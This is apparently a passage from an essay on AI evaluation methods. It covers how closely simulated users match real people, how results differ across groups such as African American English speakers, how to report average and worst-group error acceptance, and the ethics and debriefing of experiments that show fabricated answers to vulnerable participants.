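The strongest evidence for using simulated users comes from comparisons of assistants. *SimulatorArena* (2025) draws on 909 conversations in which people used language models for maths tutoring or writing documents. When the simulated users had profiles of real users' backgrounds and writing styles, their ratings of the assistants correlated at about 0.7 with people's ratings. That correlation may be high enough to distinguish strong assistants from weak ones.

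To find vulnerable users, an evaluator needs to know how people differ from the average. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested whether models can predict these differences, using four public datasets in which models had predicted particular people's survey answers. They subtracted the average human answer to each question. The models' predictions explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation that remained. Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the models in all four datasets.

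*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a more favorable result, in which models of 2,058 Americans reproduced individuals' answers with about 72% accuracy, or 88% of the consistency people showed when they answered the same questions again. But Ahn and colleagues used the same survey, and the average did better there too. A simulator could likewise predict correctly that 40% of users will accept a wrong answer without being able to identify which users will.

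When people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation around the average was stable, so random noise alone doesn't explain the models' poor predictions. More detail about each person helped only a little. In one dataset, the share of variation the models explained rose from 0.1% with no description to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with a full record of earlier surveys. Training two models on human answers made them worse at capturing how a person responds to particular questions, although in one case the predictions became almost as varied as real answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a similarly weak average correlation of 0.20 between people and the models meant to copy them.

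Simulation also makes vulnerable people look easy to identify, which is an even worse flaw for this subject. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* compared 486 Americans' belief in five false health claims with the answers of models given those people's profiles. The profiles explained 7% of the variation in the real answers and between 69% and 83% in the simulated ones. The simulated answers depended heavily on attitudes such as trust in science, which texts about misinformation often mention, and very little on whom people talk to. A developer who relied on simulated users could conclude that a questionnaire would find the gullible ones, when it would actually miss most of them.

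Simulated users also make conversation too easy for the AI. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to an AI agent. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. GPT-4o was also three times as likely to be polite. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were also more successful than real ones.

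Simulated users match real users less closely for some groups than for others. *Lost in Simulation* compared an agent's success rate with simulated users to its success rate with real ones. Averaged over levels of difficulty, the two rates differed by about 12 percentage points for speakers of standard American English and by 20 points for speakers of African American English. Changing only the model that played the user could move the agent's success rate from 67% to 76%.

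Personas are better suited to testing the assistant than to replacing its users, because they don't actually believe or reject its answers. In ConsistencyAI, Banyas and colleagues repeated each request 100 times with a single persona to measure how much a model's answers vary even when the persona stays the same, before attributing differences to who was asking. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents widely with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. In an evaluation of fabricated answers, those people would have to include the groups at risk.

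### The average or the worst group?

Averages can hide a badly served group. In *Lost in Simulation*, the agent succeeded in 45% of tasks with American participants overall. Among those aged 55 or over, it succeeded in 52% of tasks with standard English speakers but 33% with African American English speakers. This last group was also the hardest to recruit, with only 22 people instead of about 40. Each person did four tasks, so the 33% figure has a margin of error of at least ten points.

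Reporting only the worst group, by contrast, tends to exaggerate its vulnerability, because when there are many small groups, the highest measured rate is partly due to chance. Suppose ten groups of 40 people all truly accept 30% of wrong answers, and each person sees one. By chance alone, the worst group will appear to accept about 41%. With 355 people in each group, it will appear to accept about 34%.

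The two figures can also favour different assistants. Suppose a vulnerable tenth of one assistant's users accept 50 errors per 1,000 questions, and the rest accept 18. With another assistant, the numbers are 30 and 25. The first has the better average (about 21 against 26), but the second is much safer for the vulnerable tenth. A developer should publish both the average and the worst group's figure, with margins of error, and should name the groups before seeing the results. The average may matter more for a quiz app, but the choice of a medical assistant should probably depend on the worst group's figure.

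### Showing false answers to people at risk

To measure who accepts fabricated answers, an evaluator has to show some to people who may believe them. Excluding vulnerable people would spare them that risk, but developers would then have to guess what protects them.

One way to keep participants from acting on a false answer is to invent the subject as well as the answer. Akbulut and colleagues invented the food supplements in their health experiments, so nobody could buy one. But participants can't know anything about an invented supplement or look it up, which removes two of the main defences against a fabricated answer. For real subjects, the evaluator can choose harmless errors, such as a wrong heating value for coke, and shouldn't give patients false answers about their own illness.

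Telling participants beforehand which answers are false would ruin the test. Researchers can still tell them that some of the information may be wrong and that they will get corrections before they leave, though even this may make them warier than ordinary users. In the British experiment with 1,000 people, the researchers initially withheld how they had instructed the AI and kept to low-stakes topics.

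An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work of Akbulut and colleagues, who ended each session with a debriefing that included a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. People who struggle to read may need someone to go through the corrections aloud and ask them to repeat each one in their own words. A call a week later would show whether they still believe any of the false answers. If many do, the evaluator should correct them again and change the debriefing before testing anyone else.

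Paying participants a bonus for accuracy makes them more careful, but those who believe the most fabrications then earn the least. The evaluator can avoid this by paying everyone the full bonus at the end, whatever they answered.
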